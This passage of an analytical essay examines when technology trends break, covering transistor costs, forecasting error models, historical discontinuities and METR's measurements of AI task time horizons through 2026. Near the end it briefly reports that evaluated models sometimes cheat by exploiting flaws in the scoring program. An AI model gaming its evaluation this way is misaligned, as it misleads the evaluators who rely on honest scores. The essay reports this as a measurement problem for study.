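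The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records a projection by Doering that the cost per transistor would fall by about 18% a year until 2014. Asterisk cites industry estimates that it stopped falling in 2011 and then rose back to its level of around 2005. Doering had expected something like this only for chips made in small numbers, where a few buyers cover the cost of the masks that carry the circuit pattern. If the estimates are right, Moore's original trend towards cheaper transistors ended more than ten years ago. Chipmakers dispute such estimates, but they rarely publish their real costs.

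The price of computing as a whole has also fallen more slowly. Grace (2017) found that computing used to become ten times cheaper about every four years, but that this was now taking about twelve. She had only two usable data sources, and warned that they were full of errors and conflicting numbers. A more recent estimate is that AI hardware improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, or tenfold in about seven years. That is faster than the slower rate Grace found, but still well below the old one.

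These differences explain why well-informed people can disagree about whether Moore's law is dead. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was, because the same money no longer bought twice the performance. Gelsinger, by then running Intel, said it was alive and well, but he was talking about the number of transistors. Each answer also suited the speaker's company, since Nvidia was raising its prices and Intel was asking for money to build factories.

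Warnings about AI have the same weakness as earlier ones about chips. A 2023 Asterisk article describes a scenario in which slow memory becomes the bottleneck. Processors had become 90,000 times faster in twenty years, but the rate at which they could fetch data from DRAM had grown only 30-fold. In that scenario, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive around 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. A model's name is weak evidence of its scale, but by then the largest training runs had also used more than ten times the compute of GPT-4. The article mentioned ways around the bottleneck, including stacked memory and software that fetches data less often, and developers used both.

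Engineers usually identified the cause of a break in advance but predicted its timing poorly. In the table below, the time it took people to recognize a break ranges from almost none, when a company's own product failed, to fifteen years, when a slowdown only changed the slope of a long-running trend.

| Trend | How long it had held | Forecast and outcome | Earlier warnings | When people recognised the break |
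|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, based on Dennard scaling | Scaling rule about 30 years, fast clock growth about 10 | 20 to 30 GHz in 2010; actually 3.6 GHz | Dennard's team in 1974, Gelsinger in 2001, Kahng in 2002 | Intel in 2004, the roadmap in 2007 |
| Computations per joule | More than 50 years | About 100× per decade; about 14× since 2000 | The same warnings about voltage and leakage | About 15 years later |
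| Disk density and price | About 50 years, at changing rates | 40 terabytes for $40 in 2020; actually about 2 terabytes, at $20 per terabyte | Charap's team in 1997, with a limit that was far too low | A few years later, after the flood |
| Largest training runs | About 5 years | 100 times AlphaGo Zero by late 2019; reached with GPT-4 | Carey and Garfinkel, soon after OpenAI's post | By 2022, though the first estimate may have been too steep |
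| Cost per transistor | More than 40 years | 18% cheaper every year to 2014; stalled in 2011 by one estimate | Doering, for chips made in small numbers | Still in dispute |
| Memory prices | About 50 years | Tenfold cheaper every 5 years; every 14 years since 2010 | Known difficulty of shrinking the capacitor | The slowdown within about ten years; the rise since 2025 is probably a cycle |

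## How wrong have extrapolations of technological trends been?

The table above includes only trends that slowed, stalled or seemed to, so it can't show how large the error of an ordinary extrapolation is. Measuring that error requires forecasts for many technologies, including those where nothing dramatic happened. Farmer and Lafond made such forecasts by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then and comparing the results with what followed.

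For each year in each technology's record, they took the average change in cost over the previous five years and extended it to every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts across 53 technologies, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead. Five years is a very short basis for a forecast, but most of the records were short, and a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to test.

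### Why the errors grow

In symbols, Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift is

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y), and n is that year's random shock, with a standard deviation of K.

A more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every deviation from it as temporary. The two methods differ most after an unusual year. Suppose a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive than the trend. A forecaster using the straight line expects the price to return to it the next year. Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, a forecaster using one expects the price to resume its usual decline from the higher level and stay 20% above the old line unless later shocks bring it down. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

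Suppose a forecaster has observed m yearly changes and wants to know the cost t years from now. There are two sources of error:

- The future will bring t more shocks. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, which gives K² × t.
- The estimated drift is slightly off. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the t years, which makes the error t times as large and its variance t² times as large, or K² × t²/m.

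The total variance is K² × A, where

A = t + t²/m

and the typical error in y is K√A. Future shocks matter more when the forecast covers a shorter period than the record. When t equals m, the shocks and the misjudged drift contribute equally, and beyond that the drift matters more. For a forecast 20 years ahead, A is 20 + 80 = 100 with five observed changes, but only 20 + 10 = 30 with forty.

### Transistor costs ten years ahead

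Farmer and Lafond's transistor series covers 38 years, so m is 37. The drift is −0.50, which means that a transistor gets about 39% cheaper in a typical year, and K is 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead,

A = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7

K√A = 0.24 × 3.56 = 0.86

The median forecast is that costs fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Since K is an estimate, the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which is a little wider than the normal distribution. Its 95% range extends 2.03 standard errors in each direction, or a factor of about 5.7, so the forecast is that transistors will become between 26 and 840 times cheaper.

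The ends of that range, a 26-fold and an 840-fold fall, differ by a factor of 32, even though this calculation keeps the drift constant for all ten years. The median forecast reaches a 26-fold fall after six and a half years and an 840-fold fall after thirteen and a half, so a forecaster could be three and a half years early or late without any break in the trend.

Even this range is too narrow, because real shocks aren't independent. One year of slow progress often follows another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With no carry-over, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With θ set to 0.63, its predictions matched the real errors well at nearly every horizon. That value widens the range for transistors to between 14 and 1,500 times cheaper.

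The same correction can raise the estimated probability of unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the carry-over, their estimate would have been a little over 1%.

The table applies the simpler formula, without carry-over, to the four hardware series in their data and to solar panels:

| Technology | Years of data | Typical fall in one year | Median fall in ten years | 95% range |
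|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 148× | 26× to 840× |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 90× | 6× to 1,400× |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 330× | 24× to 4,600× |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 37× | 2.4× to 560× |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 2.7× | 0.9× to 8× |

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve unevenly. Across the 53 technologies, K is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no firm explanation, but they suggested that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

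Transistors were steadier than this pattern predicts. A technology with a drift of −0.50 would normally have a K of about 0.40, and its ten-year range would run from about 8-fold to 2,700-fold. So forecasters will probably be overconfident about other fast-moving technologies even if they base their error range, as well as their trend, on the history of transistors.

### Do breaks defeat forecasting?

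Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear breaks. They do not model these breaks, but their hindcasts include the resulting errors, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

The study's best evidence that trends don't often break comes from varying how many years of data each forecast uses. If trends often broke, adding older data would eventually make forecasts worse. Instead, errors kept shrinking as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as a model with a constant average rate of change predicts. However, fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for longer windows, and those with long records may be unrepresentative because they are the ones people kept making and measuring.

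The choice of technologies also favours their conclusion. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. These included crude oil, corn, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over the 20 years of data.

It makes sense to leave out products that never improved, but a forecaster partway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to leave out. If a technology's cost fell steadily for ten years and then rose at the same rate for ten more, anyone who extrapolated in year ten would have been badly wrong. But the technology would show no improvement overall, so it would fail the test and be dropped from the sample. A technology that improved for ten years and then merely stopped would usually pass, so the test tends to remove reversals but not slowdowns.

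Farmer and Lafond's results hardly changed when they removed half of the technologies at random. This shows that the results don't depend on a small group of technologies, but not how the 13 missing technologies would have affected them.

The remaining sample also has little to do with computing. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals and metals, and only four are for hardware. About half of the series cover 15 years or less. The chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Many of these chemicals are made from oil, and the oil price roughly quadrupled after October 1973, so the data may stop just before the largest break in these chemicals' trends.

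The number 8,212 also overstates how much evidence there is, because the forecasts overlap and long series produce far more of them than short ones. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting formula, the 79-year series on US milk accounts for 2,701 of them, about a third. However, Farmer and Lafond used simulations to account for the overlap, and they found broadly similar results when they gave every technology equal weight.

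Wide error ranges can also hide breaks in a trend. Kryder and Kim's forecast of disk prices was wrong by a factor of about 20 after eleven years. With the noise in Farmer and Lafond's disk series and a θ of 0.63, the 95% range over eleven years extends to a factor of 43 in either direction. The forecast's error falls within that range, so it does not look unusual, even though engineers can explain exactly why progress slowed.

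The value of θ may hide breaks in the same way. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the carry-over directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the forecast errors. They point out that short series give poor estimates, but the higher value needed to explain the errors may also make up for changes in drift that the model leaves out. If so, their ranges already include some allowance for breaks, though only for breaks about as large and frequent as those in the 53 series.

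The claim is fair to the extent that, for technologies like these, a forecaster can say roughly how large the errors will be, even with some breaks in the data. The forecasts may still be inaccurate, and the sample isn't representative enough to show how often trends in general break.

### Would it help to know the inputs?

Since inputs keep a trend going, a forecast that uses them should do better than one that uses only the date. The best-known forecasting rule of this kind is the experience curve, also called Wright's law after a 1936 study of aircraft production. It predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

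*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts from experience curves with forecasts from time trends for 51 of the same 53 technologies. The experience curves had a big advantage because they used the true future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, their forecasts were only slightly better. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

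If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r and each unit of growth changes log cost by ω, then log cost changes by a constant ω × r every year. For transistors, ω was −0.849 and r was 0.582. Their product is −0.494, almost identical to the drift of −0.498 that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

Cumulative production smooths out most of the fluctuations in production. If production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as the growth of production. The past data therefore contain few periods in which extrapolating costs over time would have given different predictions from an experience curve, which relates costs to cumulative production.

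The experience curve and the time trend would give different forecasts if production growth changed. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production halved, the experience curve would predict a 12-fold fall in cost over ten years, while the time trend would still predict a fall of about 145-fold. Lafond's team warns that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs also increase production.

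Their sample has the same weaknesses as Farmer and Lafond's, and they say it probably has a "strong sample bias". Many of the series come from earlier publications about experience curves, and researchers studying these curves had a reason to pick products that showed one. The team also used only technologies whose production was growing, so the data contain little evidence about what happens to costs when an input stops growing.

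Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller test on energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts made from various past years with actual costs in 2019 for six technologies, including solar panels, wind power and nuclear electricity, over periods of up to ten years. Models based on time or production did better than surveys of experts, but all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

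Meng's team thinks the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, as government policies and market forces pushed several technologies forward together. If that is right, the forecasts missed an acceleration, and the six technologies amount to far fewer than six independent tests because the same change affected them all. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress beyond about 11 years was slightly slower than forecast, though there was little evidence at those horizons. We therefore can't assume that extrapolations are always too optimistic or always too cautious.

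These errors don't justify relying on expert judgement instead. The experts in Meng's comparison generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though their forecasts were further from the actual costs. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts have often found the same overconfidence, with actual values too often outside the predicted range. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

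### How common are sudden jumps?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in past technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes its search of 37 trends (38 by the count on the project's main page), ranging from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The researchers then called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

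They found ten events that produced a robust jump of at least a century ahead of the trend, and five that produced a robust jump of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the trend was too unclear for that to mean much.

Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, but the bombs of 1945 were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than TNT. Another of the largest jumps was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't improve the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far.

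In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), about a third of the trends had at least one robust jump worth a century or more of progress, and trends averaged one such jump per thousand years. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general because the researchers chose trends that they or others suspected of jumping. The investigation describes its results as at most a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends.

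Measuring jumps in years causes a different problem for computing. A modest improvement can equal centuries of progress on a slow trend, but when a quantity doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a 32-fold improvement at once. A hundred-year jump requires a factor of about 10¹⁵, which no chip is likely to achieve. A jump could easily make a five-year plan useless and still be too small to count. The 95% range for transistors is three and a half years either way, well below the ten-year threshold.

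The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warship sizes had followed a curve closer to the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

Progress may return to its old rate after a jump, so a jump isn't necessarily a break. But Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It jumped in 1987 with a new material, then rose by an average of 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and the trends were not a random sample.

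The search included two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten or more years' worth of progress. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a rating four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. The image recognition program AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend in 2012, but the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

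Forecasters can't use any of these numbers to estimate how often progress slows down. The method counts only progress that arrives early, and it subtracts the years since the last record. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero. Most of the trends also track records, which can stand still but can't fall. Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser counts as a jump in building height because it stood 62.5 metres tall, when the tallest earlier structure had reached only about 13. Later pyramids reached nearly 150 metres within a century or so. The method doesn't count the almost four thousand years that followed, when nobody built anything taller.

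## Could the data show a break coming, or show that one had come?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in old records, often with decades of later data for comparison. A forecaster today has to judge whether a trend is breaking while the results are still coming in. If the trend follows an S-curve, growth slows for a while before it stalls, which gives some warning, but if the quantity doubles every few months, the slowdown may be over before anyone can measure it.

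### How much warning does an S-curve give?

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is 10% below its initial value when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. Getting from a tenth to a half takes ln 9 / r, where r is the initial growth rate. The initial doubling time is ln 2 / r, so the warning between the 10% and 50% slowdowns lasts ln 9 / ln 2, or about 3.2, initial doubling times. That is more than six years if the initial doubling time is two years, as in Moore's law, and about 13 months if it is four months.

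The table follows a curve that initially doubles every four months. The third column shows what the quantity would be if it had kept growing at its initial rate.

| Months after reaching a tenth of the ceiling | Share of the ceiling | Share expected from the exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 4.4 months |
| 4 | 18% | 22% | 4.9 months |
| 8 | 31% | 44% | 5.8 months |
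| 12 | 47% | 89% | 7.6 months |
| 16 | 64% | 178% | 11 months |

With perfect measurements, the slowdown would be obvious within a few months, but real measurements are noisy. Suppose someone tests five record-setting models, one every three months over the first 12 months in the table, and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. A straight line through the results (on a log scale) would typically give a doubling time of 5.4 months, with a 95% range from 3.4 to 12 months. That range includes the original four months, so the results are compatible with no slowdown, even though the quantity has little more than one doubling left by then.

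METR's published error ranges for individual models are about this wide. The example probably exaggerates the problem a little, because models that take the same test share some of their error, and that part cancels out when we compare them.

### How does METR measure a time horizon?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists current results and explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful completion times. An AI agent then attempts the same task, usually six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is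 50%.

At the task length where a model succeeds half the time overall, its success rate still varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR first tested GPT-5, in August 2025, its time horizon at 50% success was 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% success it was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in performance changes the horizon a lot. If GPT-5 had succeeded ten percentage points more often on tasks near its 50% horizon, that horizon would have been about 1.6 times as long.

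In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The table shows five of the new values and METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
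| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
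| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If each of the three values in the last column held for two years from Opus 4.5, the slowest would give a time horizon of about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks. The middle one would give about 255 hours, and the fastest about 1,600 hours, or nearly ten months of full-time work.

The change in the middle row shows that new test tasks can make a trend steeper, and so look like a break, without any change in the AI systems. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although METR was testing mostly the same models. On the expanded tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

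### Did time horizons start to level off in 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, fell on 6 June 2025, before the last of these models.

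The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the curve and the data, was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are apparently in squared minutes, so the S-curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

That result is less decisive than it looks, because the comparison favored the S-curve. Ge and the Bastanis fitted the S-curve to the time horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Errors on the early models hardly count when measured in minutes. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about half a minute, and a curve that put it at three minutes, six times the actual value, would add only 0.4 to the mean squared error. A miss of 60 minutes on one recent model would add 240. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

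METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so fitting the raw minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. In the January table, GPT-4's range is about 5 minutes wide and Opus 4.5's is more than nine hours. One could defend this weighting because it favors recent models, which are of most interest to anyone who suspects a plateau. But fitting logarithms avoids the problem, and it is also the natural choice when the question is whether the growth rate has changed.

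Ge and the Bastanis also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a system's time horizon is a product:

time horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mainly from a larger model and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training the model to work through a problem in steps. Developers began doing this on a large scale with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each kind of ability follows its own S-curve. As in Kurzweil's cascade of technologies, one can drive progress while the other levels off, but once both have levelled off, progress stops until someone finds a third.

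The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026. After that, the exponential kept climbing, while the product of base ability and reasoning flattened.

The product of S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for the same product built from exponentials. Ge and the Bastanis saw this as support for S-curves. But METR's single exponential is a special case of the product of exponentials, with reasoning ability set to zero, and its error was 340. A flexible model can't fit worse than its special case if both are fitted to the same target. Here the targets differed, because the products were fitted to success on individual tasks. The scores therefore depend on the fitting method at least as much as on the shape of the curve.

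Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. METR nearly agrees with them on that narrower point. It doesn't fit logistic curves because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

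### The models that followed

A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling. The simple S-curve's inflection point falls around June 2025, when the record horizon was roughly 100 minutes by METR's estimates at the time, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper came out but too late for its dataset, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. That estimate didn't rule out the ceiling because its error range was so wide (110 to 1,268 minutes). The estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, did rule it out, since even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), is well above 200 minutes.

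Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes fun of the S-curve for getting the very next model wrong. Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but complains that forecasters tend to expect this just when they are doing their analysis. He also cites United Nations projections that kept predicting an end to falling birth rates, and energy forecasts that every year expected the growth of solar power to level off. If we don't understand a trend, he would assume by default that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

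Alexander chose cases in which people expected a slowdown too early, and Intel's 2001 clock speed forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, so we can't tell from these examples which mistake is more common. But they show that being able to draw an S-curve through the data is poor evidence that growth is about to stop.

The product of S-curves is harder to judge, because it didn't predict a slowdown until mid-2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

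If a work week is 40 hours, the record rose from 12 to 40 hours between February and September 2026, doubling about every four months. This is only a rough check because METR used different tasks for the two figures. It gives no sign of a plateau, but Astra was released only three months after the predicted turning point. A doubling time fitted to several years of models would also barely change after such a short slowdown.

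### The acceleration of 2024

METR's data had already contained a break in the other direction. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019. They also mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but only as a side note because they had just six models to base this on.

It made sense to be cautious about whether the trend had changed. Suppose the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 days, the two values METR later found on its original tasks. Horizons would then be 1.7 times as long as the old trend predicts after six months, and 2.8 times as long after a year. The error range for a single model typically extended to about a factor of two in either direction, so the difference would take most of a year to stand out.

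Some readers saw GPT-5 as evidence against an acceleration. In the LessWrong thread where tdo posted the result, one commenter compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success with the curve in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which growth itself keeps speeding up. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would get there. The commenter was right to doubt the curve, since even Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour at 80% success in February 2026. But horizons could fall short of such a steep curve and still grow much faster than they did before 2024.

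METR also expanded its set of tasks, which changed the measured growth rate. The increase in time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 corresponds to a doubling every 126 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on the expanded set. By January 2026, METR's estimates of the doubling time for models since 2024 were well below seven months on both sets.

Epoch AI found a similar break in its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the acceleration, because Epoch's index doesn't use human completion times.

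The two findings may still share a weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in those fields, which makes them good targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, in which models couldn't use external tools. Developers hadn't focused their training on that setup. However, the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

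If the acceleration began around April 2024, as Epoch's index suggests, it took almost two years to become reasonably clear. Meanwhile, forecasters had to choose between the long-run trend and a faster one based on a few models. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a record time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate because growth might have sped up. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Opus 4.6 got halfway to 24 hours about five weeks later, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

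### A jump or a new slope?

After Opus 4.6 came out, it was unclear whether progress had accelerated a second time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. But the error range was so wide that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

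In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, conducted with access to results from unreleased models. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees with METR, but notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

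A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the growth rate look alike at first. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 6 points and then continues at the old rate, it will be about 12 points above its starting level after five months. If its growth rate doubles instead, it will be 12.5 points above. After ten months the gains are 18.5 and 25 points, which are much easier to tell apart. The difference keeps growing, so a long-range forecast depends on which change happened.

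dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart in several ways, for example with only the public models or only the largest model of each generation. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone. But the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's report was heavily redacted, so readers outside the company couldn't check much of the evidence.

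### What happens when the test runs out of hard tasks?

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The expanded collection had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

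For Opus 4.6, the high end of the error range is more than 12 times the low end, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty about one model covers more than 14 months of progress, which is longer than the 13 months of warning that an S-curve would give. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

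When a benchmark lacks tasks hard enough to challenge the models, progress can look slower or faster than it is. A percentage score flattens as it approaches 100%, even if the models keep improving. A time horizon can rise sharply, because the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% moves beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to estimate it.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right that a stricter standard would keep the existing tasks useful for longer, but the standard can't be raised very far. METR says measuring horizons at 99% would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

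A different test had the same problem in September 2026. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, had measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it forecast that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028, so the gap was large enough to see despite the imprecise measurement.

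### Corrections and cheating

Some apparent changes in a trend come from the analysis. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. This 17% reduction is small compared with the error range, but it is larger than the 10% gap between an exponential and an S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling.

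METR also has to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. It uses software to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The scoring rule matters because, as the GPT-5 example showed, ten percentage points of success can move the horizon by a factor of 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR gave three values that depended on how it scored cheating, and it warned that they weren't robust.

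The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic assumptions about human completion times. METR's task lengths come only from people who succeeded, and including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

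If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, but the public data couldn't settle whether it did.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more broadly that the testers are a very small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of someone's job, but weaker reasons to doubt that growth sped up, unless the bias affects recent models more than older ones.

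### Do other measures agree?

For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like a test that is too easy, the evaluation-design task can't show whether models are improving if every model scores zero. It also can't show how soon one might succeed.

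OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these figures puts the 50% time horizon at a little over two hours in October, far below the work week that METR reportedly found on its own tasks.

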